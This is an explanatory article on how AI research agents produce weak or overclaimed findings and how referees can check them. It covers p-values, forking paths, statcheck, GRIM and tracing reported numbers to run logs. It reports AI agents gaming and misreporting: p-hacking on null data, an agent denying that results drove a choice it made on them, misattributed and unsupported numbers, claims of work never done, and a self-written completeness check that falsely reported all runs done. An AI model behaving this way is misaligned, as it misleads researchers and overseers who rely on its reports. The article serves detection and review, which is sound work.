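# Catching overclaiming and weak statistics in AI-assisted empirical research

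## How AI agents do empirical research, and how weak statistics arise

Empirical research draws conclusions from data, and language models (programs that generate text and code) now do a good part of it. A research agent is a language model with tools that plans and runs analyses or experiments and writes up the results, with little or no human help. Its papers can have the same faults that papers by people have long had. The agent may pick an analysis because it gave a welcome answer, copy a number from the wrong run, or overclaim, which means drawing a conclusion stronger than the paper's evidence supports. Judging such a paper requires some understanding of how the agent works and how a competent analysis can still give a false result.

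### From prompt to paper

A researcher typically starts by giving a folder of datasets and a question to a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which can read files and run code. In an example from *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), the question is how a minimum wage affects employment. The researcher's instructions may specify the whole design or only ask for something interesting. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report.

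The three economists also had an agent analyse about 3,000 subsamples of the data from a well-known minimum-wage study, and sorted the agent's steps by purpose. In the first tenth of the work, 85% of the steps were spent looking at the data. In 97.9% of the runs, the agent ran some analysis before it wrote any script to a file, so it had nearly always seen results before it committed to an analysis. In 23.5% of the runs, it changed the final analysis script after it had begun the report.

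Other agents produce a finished paper. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) divides their work into six stages: planning, literature retrieval, execution, interpretation, writing, and a final check of their own report. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Fujimura set only a broad area, societal problems that open data can address, and reported all five runs of the evaluation. In each run, the agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, chose one, carried out the study on a laptop, drafted a paper, and revised it after a different model reviewed it. The drafts took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, with no research advice from a person.

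Such a run produces a paper, code, data and a run log, which records the agent's commands, code, outputs and intermediate results. In the instructions, Fujimura asked for an unusually full log. It held plans saved before the experiments that used them, a timeline, every claim with its evidence and a note if the claim was exploratory, and a single command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure.

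### How common this is

The best figures on the use of coding agents come from the social sciences. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). While 81% had used some generative AI in research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using an agent that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Anthropic sells the most popular of these agents, and the invitation offered access to it, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. But the survey is nine months old and the tools have improved a great deal since, so use may now be higher.

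In one survey, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than colleagues in the same discipline and career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. The survey does not establish whether the agents caused the difference or whether productive people adopted them early.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

Suppose a trial assigns half of 2,000 jobseekers at random to a support programme and compares employment a year later. The null hypothesis is that the programme has no effect. Even if that is true, the two halves will differ somewhat by luck. The p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, a significant result is a false positive,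 and a valid test produces one at most 5% of the time. That guarantee holds for a test the researcher chose before seeing the data.

Effect size is how large the difference is, in natural units or on a standard scale. Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, and Pearson's r measures correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated this trial. A test fixed in advance found the effect in 78.8% of the simulated trials when the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points (d = 0.127), and in 99.0% when it raised employment by 9.6 points (d = 0.190).

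The chance that a significant result is false depends on the study's power and on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, though people often misread p = 0.03 as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses at a 5% significance threshold, and 100 of them are true effects. With 80% power, it finds 80 of the true effects and gets 45 false positives from the 900 true nulls, so 36% of the significant results are false. With 30% power, it finds only 30 true effects alongside the same 45 false positives, and the share rises to 60%. Low power also inflates the estimated size of the effects that reach significance, because in a small study only an overestimate is large enough to pass the threshold.

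### How several tries produce a finding

All this supposed one test for each hypothesis. If an analyst runs k independent tests of true null hypotheses, each has a 0.95 chance of staying above the threshold, all of them together have a chance of 0.95^k, and the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is therefore

1 − 0.95^k.

For five tests this is 23%, for 10 it is 40%, for 20 it is 64%, and for 50 it is 92%.

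Analyses of the same dataset are not independent. Most are alternative specifications, where a specification is one complete set of analysis choices (sample, variables, controls, model and test). Two specifications that differ in a single control variable will usually give nearly the same p-value, so the second adds little to the chance of a false positive. For two-sided tests on jointly normal estimates, which approximately describes most regression work, correlation can only lower the chance of at least one false positive relative to independent tests. At the 5% significance level, that chance is between 5% and 40% for ten such specifications, depending on how much they differ.

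P-hacking means trying specifications until one gives the wanted result and then reporting that one. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated an analyst with four ordinary kinds of flexibility, such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding participants after a first look at the data. This flexibility raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%.

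The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a subtler version in 2013, which they called the garden of forking paths. Forking paths are the many defensible specifications an analyst could use, when the choice among them depends on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues give a simple case. An agent studying the minimum wage could look at teenagers or at adults. It sees that employment moved more among teenagers, reasonably decides to study them, runs one test and reports it accurately. If employment had moved more among adults, it would have tested adults. The procedure therefore had two chances of a false positive, even though the agent ran only one test. If the groups are independent and the agent follows whichever shows the stronger result, the false positive rate is 9.75%. This can happen even if nobody wanted a particular answer, because the agent uses the same data to choose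 the analysis and to run the test.

A run log from the same authors gives an example. A user at an imagined think tank asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and public support for welfare. The agent, GPT-6-Luna, ran one regression on each of six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", with p = 0.0123. In its log, it called the other regressions a check of breadth and denied that results were driving its decision. If the six tests were independent, the chance of a smallest p-value of 0.0123 or less would be 1 − (1 − 0.0123)^6, or about 7%. Attitudes to different welfare programmes tend to be correlated, so the chance is probably below 7%, though certainly above 1.23%.

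A third practice, hypothesising after the results are known, hides the first two. An author presents a pattern found in the data as the prediction that the study set out to test. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing in 1998. A paper written this way about the think tank's data would have an introduction on immigration and support for the unemployed, report one regression, and leave out the other five outcomes.

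Researchers can measure how much this matters with current agents by giving them data that contain no real effect. Gunsilius and colleagues generated copies of the jobseeker trial in which the programme had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. The data had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and 18 independent tests would yield at least one false positive 60% of the time. Searching through the outcomes alone could therefore explain Opus's 54%. GPT-6-Luna's 98% corresponds to about 76 independent tests, so it must have searched subgroups and alternative regressions too.

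The prompt asked for something compelling, and an agent with a narrower task has less room to choose what to analyze. Still, the analyses were sound. On fresh data with no effects, GPT-6-Luna's finished programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as they should. A referee who checks only whether the reported regression is a proper one will therefore find nothing wrong.

### The replication record

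Researchers produced many unreliable findings before they had AI agents. The project that made the problem famous repeated 100 psychology studies and published its results in 2015. According to The New York Times (2026), its results matched the originals 39% of the time. A later project on 50 cancer-biology experiments confirmed fewer than half.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (April 2026) reports its replication results. The teams retested 274 claims from 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018, using new data or existing data that the original studies had not used. They obtained a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. Their median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, so small replication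 samples do not explain the failures. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project retested only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates. The success rate also depends on how replications are judged, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen criteria. A failed replication does not show that the original finding was false, but shrinkage of that size is hard to reconcile with the published effects being right on average.

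A sister study bears more directly on forking paths, because it held the data fixed. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse it. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d, but 74% reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect. Results can vary much more on individual questions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which 29 teams analysed identical data and reported odds ratios from 0.89, a slight negative association, to 2.93, nearly a tripling of the odds. Neither the teams' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained the spread.

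Getting the same numbers is difficult even with the same data. The Institute for Replication had teams check 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset and only 28.4% from the raw data. Many of the problems came from data cleaning and exclusions before the final analysis.

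### What agents change

The most important change is that one more analysis now costs very little. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), a run in which an agent fitted 100 specifications cost about $1.68. At that price, a contrary result is also easy to get. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and allowed them to make only defensible choices. The agent told to find that vitamin D is associated with less depression reported p = 0.0006, while the agent told to find no correlation reported p = 0.855.

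The two estimates are closer than the p-values suggest. Per unit of vitamin D, the first agent found a change of −0.0045 points on the depression scale. The second found a change of +0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule the effect out. Even so, two papers written from these runs would seem to contradict each other.

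The number of AI-generated papers has grown as well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) says that one closed system, FARS, produced over 100 papers for a reported $104,000, or at most about $1,000 each. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who run a University of Zurich project that generates policy evaluations from start to finish, consider it infeasible to check papers by hand at that scale (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026).

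Clumsy writing and broken code used to be rough signs of careless work, but agents have largely removed both. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that using an agent instead of a chatbot eliminates almost all loud failures, where a script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of silent failures, where the script runs but returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones a reader cannot see.

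Agents also make research easier to check in some ways, and reviewers should take advantage of this. People rarely write down the regressions that found nothing, but an agent's log can keep them all. A reviewer can also reset an agent and run it again on altered data to see whether it would have chosen the same analysis, which is impossible with a human analyst who remembers the first result. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, found that agents could reproduce a large share of published results from the original data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a model over 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some of the flagged discrepancies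 may be trivial, but no human team had the time to look for them.

In Fujimura's five runs, the reviewing model reran the analysis in every first draft and reproduced the reported numbers. It objected mainly to how the results were interpreted. One draft's abstract reported a gain from satellite data, although the planned control runs with scrambled satellite data had produced changes just as large. After the review, the agent revised the draft to say that the gain had not been established.

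An agent can keep good records and still write a paper that doesn't match them. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in the computational and physical sciences and submit the full working directory with every paper. A model then graded each submission on research integrity, including whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. The grading was strict, since failing a single criterion failed the whole submission. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 of the 135 submissions passed.

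## Tracing every reported number to the run that produced it

Most of the mismatches in the 114 submissions that failed can be found only by opening the agent's files, and a referee often has only the PDF. The referee can still catch some errors, because the statistics in a paper constrain one another. A p-value follows from its test statistic, and the mean of whole-number answers must equal a whole number divided by the sample size. Checking this comes first because it takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone's cooperation.

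### Recomputing p-values

Suppose a paper compares two groups of 20 people and reports t(38) = 1.85, p = 0.03. The t statistic is the difference between the group means divided by its standard error. The 38 is the degrees of freedom, which is 40 people minus the two estimated group means. Together they determine the p-value, which is 0.072 for a two-sided test, one that counts differences in either direction. The paper therefore presents a non-significant result as significant.

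A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, would give 0.036, which rounds to 0.04. A mistake in the degrees of freedom can't explain the 0.03 either, since even an infinite sample would give 0.064. Either the t or the p must be wrong. If the true t was 2.25, the p-value is right and the finding is still statistically significant.

The free program statcheck does this for a whole article. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues introduced it in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015) and ran it on 30,717 articles. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for t, F, r, χ² and Z statistics in American Psychological Association (APA) format, and recomputes each p-value, assuming a two-sided test. It flags a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if it moves the result across the 0.05 threshold,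 as in the example above.

The program allows for rounding. A t of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, but the program accepts t(28) = 2.0, p < .05 because the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498. If the article contains a word such as "one-tailed", the program also accepts a p-value that would be right for a one-sided test.

Of the 16,695 articles with results that statcheck could read, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). People may check welcome results less carefully, but journals that prefer significant results would produce the same pattern. Some of these errors are harmless. For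 example, if an author types F = 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck flags a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is correct.

Routine use of statcheck seems to help. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that adopted the program and two similar journals that did not, and finds that inconsistencies fell steeply in the journals that used it.

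Psychologists have argued about statcheck's false alarms since 2016, when Thomas Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* pointed out that the program cannot handle corrected p-values. If an analyst runs five tests, gets p = 0.008 on one of them, and multiplies it by five to allow for the number of tests, statcheck flags the correctly reported 0.04. Nuijten and colleagues had thought this rare, because only 0.3% of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of that correction. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) found that corrections were more common than that, but not common enough to explain the high error rates. It estimated that statcheck passes at least 96% of correct results.

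The argument was partly about whether authors should get a chance to check a flag before anyone posts it on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The German psychologists' society DGP (2016) asked for this. Statcheck's developers answered in *Statcheck response* (2016) that authors can comment on PubPeer too, and that nobody can stop others from running the program. A referee can avoid this dispute by raising a flag with the authors as a question. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, notes that a flag shows only that the reported numbers are inconsistent, and the p-value may be correct.

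For papers by research agents, the results statcheck misses are a bigger problem than its false alarms. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check of 49 articles and found that it had extracted 67.5% of the results. It mostly missed results in tables and results with another number between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings. It skipped "t=1.2, df=34, p=.56" and results with a thousands comma in the degrees of freedom, as in t(1,234), and it mistook R² for χ². He concluded that nobody should use it to look for errors. That seems too strong for a psychology manuscript in APA format, but few journals outside psychology use the format. In an economics or machine-learning paper, a report without errors may only mean that statcheck extracted no results, so the number it extracted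 matters as much as the number it flagged.

*Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that recomputes p-values from tables, including those that authors mark only with asterisks. A referee can also do this by hand. For example, a regression coefficient of 0.240 with a standard error of 0.130 gives a ratio of 1.85, so p is about 0.065 in a large sample. An asterisk for p < 0.05 beside that coefficient is a mistake unless the authors used a one-sided test. For a confidential manuscript in APA format, a referee can use the web version of statcheck, which does not store uploaded files.

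### Means that cannot exist

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives an example in which 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7 and a paper reports their mean answer as 5.19. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, and the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19.

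GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means, and the example shows the whole method. If the measure averages several questions, the referee first multiplies the number of people by the number of questions. The R package scrutiny has functions that apply GRIM to many means at once. According to *Kurate* (2026), a related test called GRIMMER checks standard deviations in the same way.

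The test is strongest in small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a random typing error has a 72% chance of producing an impossible mean. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more a mean with two decimals always passes. For a percentage with one decimal, the test works on samples of fewer than 1,000, which makes it useful for AI papers that report accuracy on a small benchmark. With 150 questions, a single run can't have an accuracy of 87.5%, since 131 correct answers make 87.3% and 132 make 88.0%. An average of four runs can, so the referee should ask whether the figure is an average before calling it an error.

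Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and got data or a direct answer for nine. All nine contained a real reporting error, often a mundane one such as counting excluded participants, selecting the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, or copying a number from the wrong place. In one of the nine, Brown and Heathers had caused some of the apparent errors themselves by mistaking an average of several questions for a single question.

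Both tests catch the kind of slips people make when retyping results. An agent's script normally computes t and p together, so the two agree even if the agent copies both from the wrong regression. The tests are also weak against made-up results, and *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that they were not designed for papers in which a language model has invented entire tables. A paper that fails has a problem, but a pass is only weak evidence that an agent's numbers are right, so a referee who can get the files should check them too.

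### Papers that come with their files

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is the most detailed public test of whether agents' papers match their files. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Each of the nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, and had no time limit. The agents therefore knew from the start that every number in their papers had to trace to a log entry.

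The benchmark grades each submission on whether it is honest about the work, whether it includes all the required files, and whether it meets the scientist's standard. Only one of the 135 submissions included all the files, and none met the scientist's standard. The 21 that passed on honesty came from three agents: GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.

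Strict grading explains only part of this. If passing 90% of the integrity criteria were enough, those three agents would pass on 13, 9 and 9 papers, and the other six would still pass on none. Among the 114 failures, the judging model found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradict the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent never did in 68. It found only two with hard-coded results, where the agent types a number into the program and presents it as computed.

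The agents had several chances to find these errors, because the researchers restarted each agent up to five times when it stopped and asked it to check whether its submission was complete. They then read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (functions used in a quantum algorithm) at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, and the agent trusted that result in later reviews, although four planned experiments had never run.

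The judge was GPT-6-Astra, which also wrote the submissions that did best. The researchers asked the scientists for their opinions of a sample of the papers, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal. This agreement supports the finding that no paper met the standard, but it is weaker evidence for the integrity verdicts, which depend on files that a scientist reading only the paper would not see.

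### Fabricated and misattributed numbers

An agent can fabricate a number by reporting a value that no run produced. It can also misattribute one, reporting a value that exists in its files but comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the paper says. Both count as integrity failures, but they call for different responses. A fabricated result is a reason to distrust everything else in the paper, while a misattributed number can be replaced with the correct one, which is often in the same folder, and the conclusion may or may not still hold.

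*Beyond fabrication* measures how common each is. It first goes through the benchmark's 540 judgments, four for each submission, one criterion at a time. Submissions failed the criterion that the paper should match the code in 52% of cases, the criterion that numbers should be traceable in 38%, and the criterion against hard-coded values in 1%. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) where the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

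The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other non-results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source, found 47 only in the wrong place, and could not find 6 at all. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were therefore misattributed. The sample overrepresented easily traceable numbers by design, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated the misattributed share at 81%. The six missing numbers may not be fabricated either, since an agent can compute a value while writing and never save it.

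The misattributed numbers fall into a few patterns. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the files recorded that value for the baseline. Another reported the result of a single seed as the average of three. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds.

These results all come from one benchmark, and the ratio could be different for regressions on survey data. Both people who labelled the numbers were members of the research team, but they did not see the checker's verdicts, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both of them labelled.

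### Why searching for the number fails

Searching the files for a reported value can't catch a misattributed number, because such a number is, by definition, in the files. In the labelled samples, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepts numbers that are simply wrong, because a working directory can hold thousands of values. When the researchers deliberately altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched a value in the files.

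*Beyond fabrication* therefore introduces a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It collects every result in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. For a number in running text it takes the surrounding 160 characters as context, and for a number in a table it takes the row label, column header and caption. It then searches only the result files that the agent's programs wrote, where each value also has a context, such as its column header or the name under which the program saved it. If C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and E is the set around a matching value in the files, the match scores

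|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where the bars count words. With ten words in the paper's context, six in the file's and four in common, the score is 4 / (√12 × √10), or about 0.37. The threshold is 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, made by slightly changing the last digits of the reported number. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits" and gave the match a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human label was "wrong source".

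The two parts protect against different mistakes. Requiring a good context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were truly traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not improve that figure, but they cut the acceptance rate for deliberately altered values from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent invented results.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable according to the human labels. The rules were fixed before anyone labelled a number, so tuning did not inflate the 92%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 84% to 97%. The trade-off is low coverage, since the checker certified only 23% of the results in the papers set aside for the final test.

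A result marked "not verified" is therefore not necessarily false. The checker did not certify 31 results in the final test, but 19 of them were traceable, so a referee who rejected every uncertified number would be wrong more often than right. The checker missed those 19 because the sentence contained several numbers, neighbouring results looked alike, or a log line with a vague label scored higher.

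A language model makes the opposite error. Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 results the researchers had not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

The researchers also ran the checker on the 99 of 135 submissions it could process. The certified shares below are minimums because the checker misses many traceable numbers.

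| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Average share of numbers certified | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 76% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 63% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 17% | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 17% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12% | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 9% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 8% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 8% | 12 |

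Claude Opus 5.5 is unusual because the judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, yet the checker could certify few of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each paper, so its rating mainly reflects the headline results. Opus may get those right and be careless with the rest, or it may write sentences that the checker handles badly. A review of 14 of its uncertified numbers found both problems.

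### A second judge

How many papers fail also depends on which model grades them. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions under the same criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. The two models agreed on 22 papers, and Claude was more lenient on seven of the other eight.

Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though with 30 papers that could be chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Nobody has worked out which judge was right where they disagreed. Another judge might therefore find fewer than 114 failures out of 135, but even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30 papers.

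### Checking a paper step by step

A referee with access to the files can begin with the headline numbers, meaning those in the abstract and any others that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. There are rarely more than ten. Ten more, chosen at random, are also worth checking because of the doubt about Opus 5.5's less prominent numbers. If a quarter of a paper's numbers are misattributed, ten random checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. If only 5% are misattributed, the probability is 40%, so ten checks that find no errors don't show that the rest of the paper's numbers are correctly attributed.

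For each number, the referee should ask which run produced it, and accept only an answer that gives a file, a place in that file and the command that wrote it. The referee should check the label as carefully as the value. One paper in the labelled sample reported a relative error of 0.045 for its proposed method. The files did contain 0.0453, but it was under the name "rel_l2_std", where "std" means standard deviation, and it came from a different experiment. A referee who searched only for the value would have missed the mismatch. If the authors can't name a source, the number is unverified, and the next step is to produce it again.

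Rerunning a paper's code shows whether it produces the reported number. An ordinary regression should match to the last printed digit, while results from a model trained with random seeds will vary somewhat. Recomputing the result with new code written from the paper's description also shows whether the description is accurate. An agent can do this cheaply. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), an agent received the claim, the data and the original paper, wrote its own analysis, and returned a test statistic and a conclusion, with model costs capped at $5 per run. The researchers asked it for one reasonable analysis, not necessarily the one in the original paper, so if its number differs, the referee should first check whether it used the same sample, controls and test.

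A number can come from the right run and still mislead if the paper misdescribes that run. The last step is therefore to compare the methods section with the code and logs. This step deserves the most time because mismatches between them were the most common integrity failure in the benchmark. The quickest things to check are the sample size after exclusions, the control variables, the number of seeds, the length of training, and whether every condition received the same treatment. The referee should also find the line of code that applies each equation in the paper, because one agent described a term in its model that the final simulation never used. The list of planned experiments should come from the plan the agent saved before it started, because using the agent's own checklist may give the referee the same "41/41" that Claude Fable 5 got.

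## Finding out how many analyses were tried

A paper can pass all these checks and still mislead if its authors ran a hundred analyses and reported only the most favourable one. Every number traces to a real run, and the methods section describes that run accurately. But the reader also needs to know about the other ninety-nine, which final reports seldom mention.

### Why reviewers miss a search

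Miao and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They took four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, short paragraphs that give the agent a belief, and gave each persona to 20 agents. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 to report. A run took about 15 minutes.

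The agents reported results that matched their beliefs. On immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and stated their views. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. In Z statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error), the agents' gap was 5.7, about nine times the human gap of 0.6. The opposed agents therefore disagreed much more about the strength of the evidence than the human teams did.

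The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. The opposed agents still disagreed by 0.008.

A different model reviewed a summary of each of the 160 reported analyses. The summaries gave the outcome, sample, controls, model and type of standard error, which is roughly what a journal article reports. The model passed 137 analyses, and its pass rate did not differ significantly between opposed personas. People with PhD-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an agent had produced them. Of these, 31 passed by majority vote. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass is not strong evidence of quality. But the gaps above come only from the 137 analyses that the model passed, so obvious errors can't explain them.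 Reviewers looked for mistakes in the reported specification, and choosing that specification from among 100 does not introduce a mistake into it.

Because the experiment required every agent to fit 100 specifications and pick one, it shows what a search can do but provides little evidence of how often agents search without being told to.

### Exploration and selection

The logs show two separate sources of bias. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results grew over the next nine rounds as they explored different kinds of specification. It grew again when each agent chose an analysis to report, because the chosen analysis was closer to its persona's belief than the average analysis in its last round.

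Each step of an analysis can look reasonable. Two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and found slightly lower welfare support where immigration was higher. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its belief. The pro-immigration agent suspected that the countries differed in other ways, so it compared each country only with itself over time, as many economists would have. The choice of immigration measure had a larger effect on the results. Specifications that used the flow of new arrivals had about five times the odds of a positive estimate, and pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using that measure.

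After biased selection, the log still contains the results that the agent passed over, so a referee can find them. But biased exploration may leave nothing to find, since an agent that never tried the other measure has no unwelcome result to discard. A log in which every specification leads to the same conclusion is therefore only partly reassuring, and the referee may need to run some analyses that the agent didn't.

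### Many analysts, one dataset

Analysts can disagree this much even when they have no stake in the answer. The 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players; 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The immigration survey comes from a larger exercise in which 73 teams produced both positive and negative estimates. The organisers coded the teams' decisions in detail, but *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the factors they identified explained only 2.6% of the variance and left 95.2% unexplained.

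In a finance study, 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. The variation between the teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. A standard error doesn't include this variation, so it can leave out about as much uncertainty as it measures. The study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

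AI agents make such exercises cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents tested six similar hypotheses on a US fund for $1,558 in total. The agents disagreed too, often because of a single choice. Whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance in estimates of its yearly growth. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. It shrank sharply only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated those reports.

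Agreement among agents can also come from shared habits. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, repeated the European exercise with GPT-5.2 and found a narrower spread of estimates than among the human teams. The estimates were also shifted on the more complex hypotheses. The model mostly fitted a straight-line trend, almost never used daily data, and rarely removed outliers, while the human teams varied more on all three. Other OpenAI models made similar choices. Agreement among ten agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent analysts.

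### How agents behave by default and under pressure

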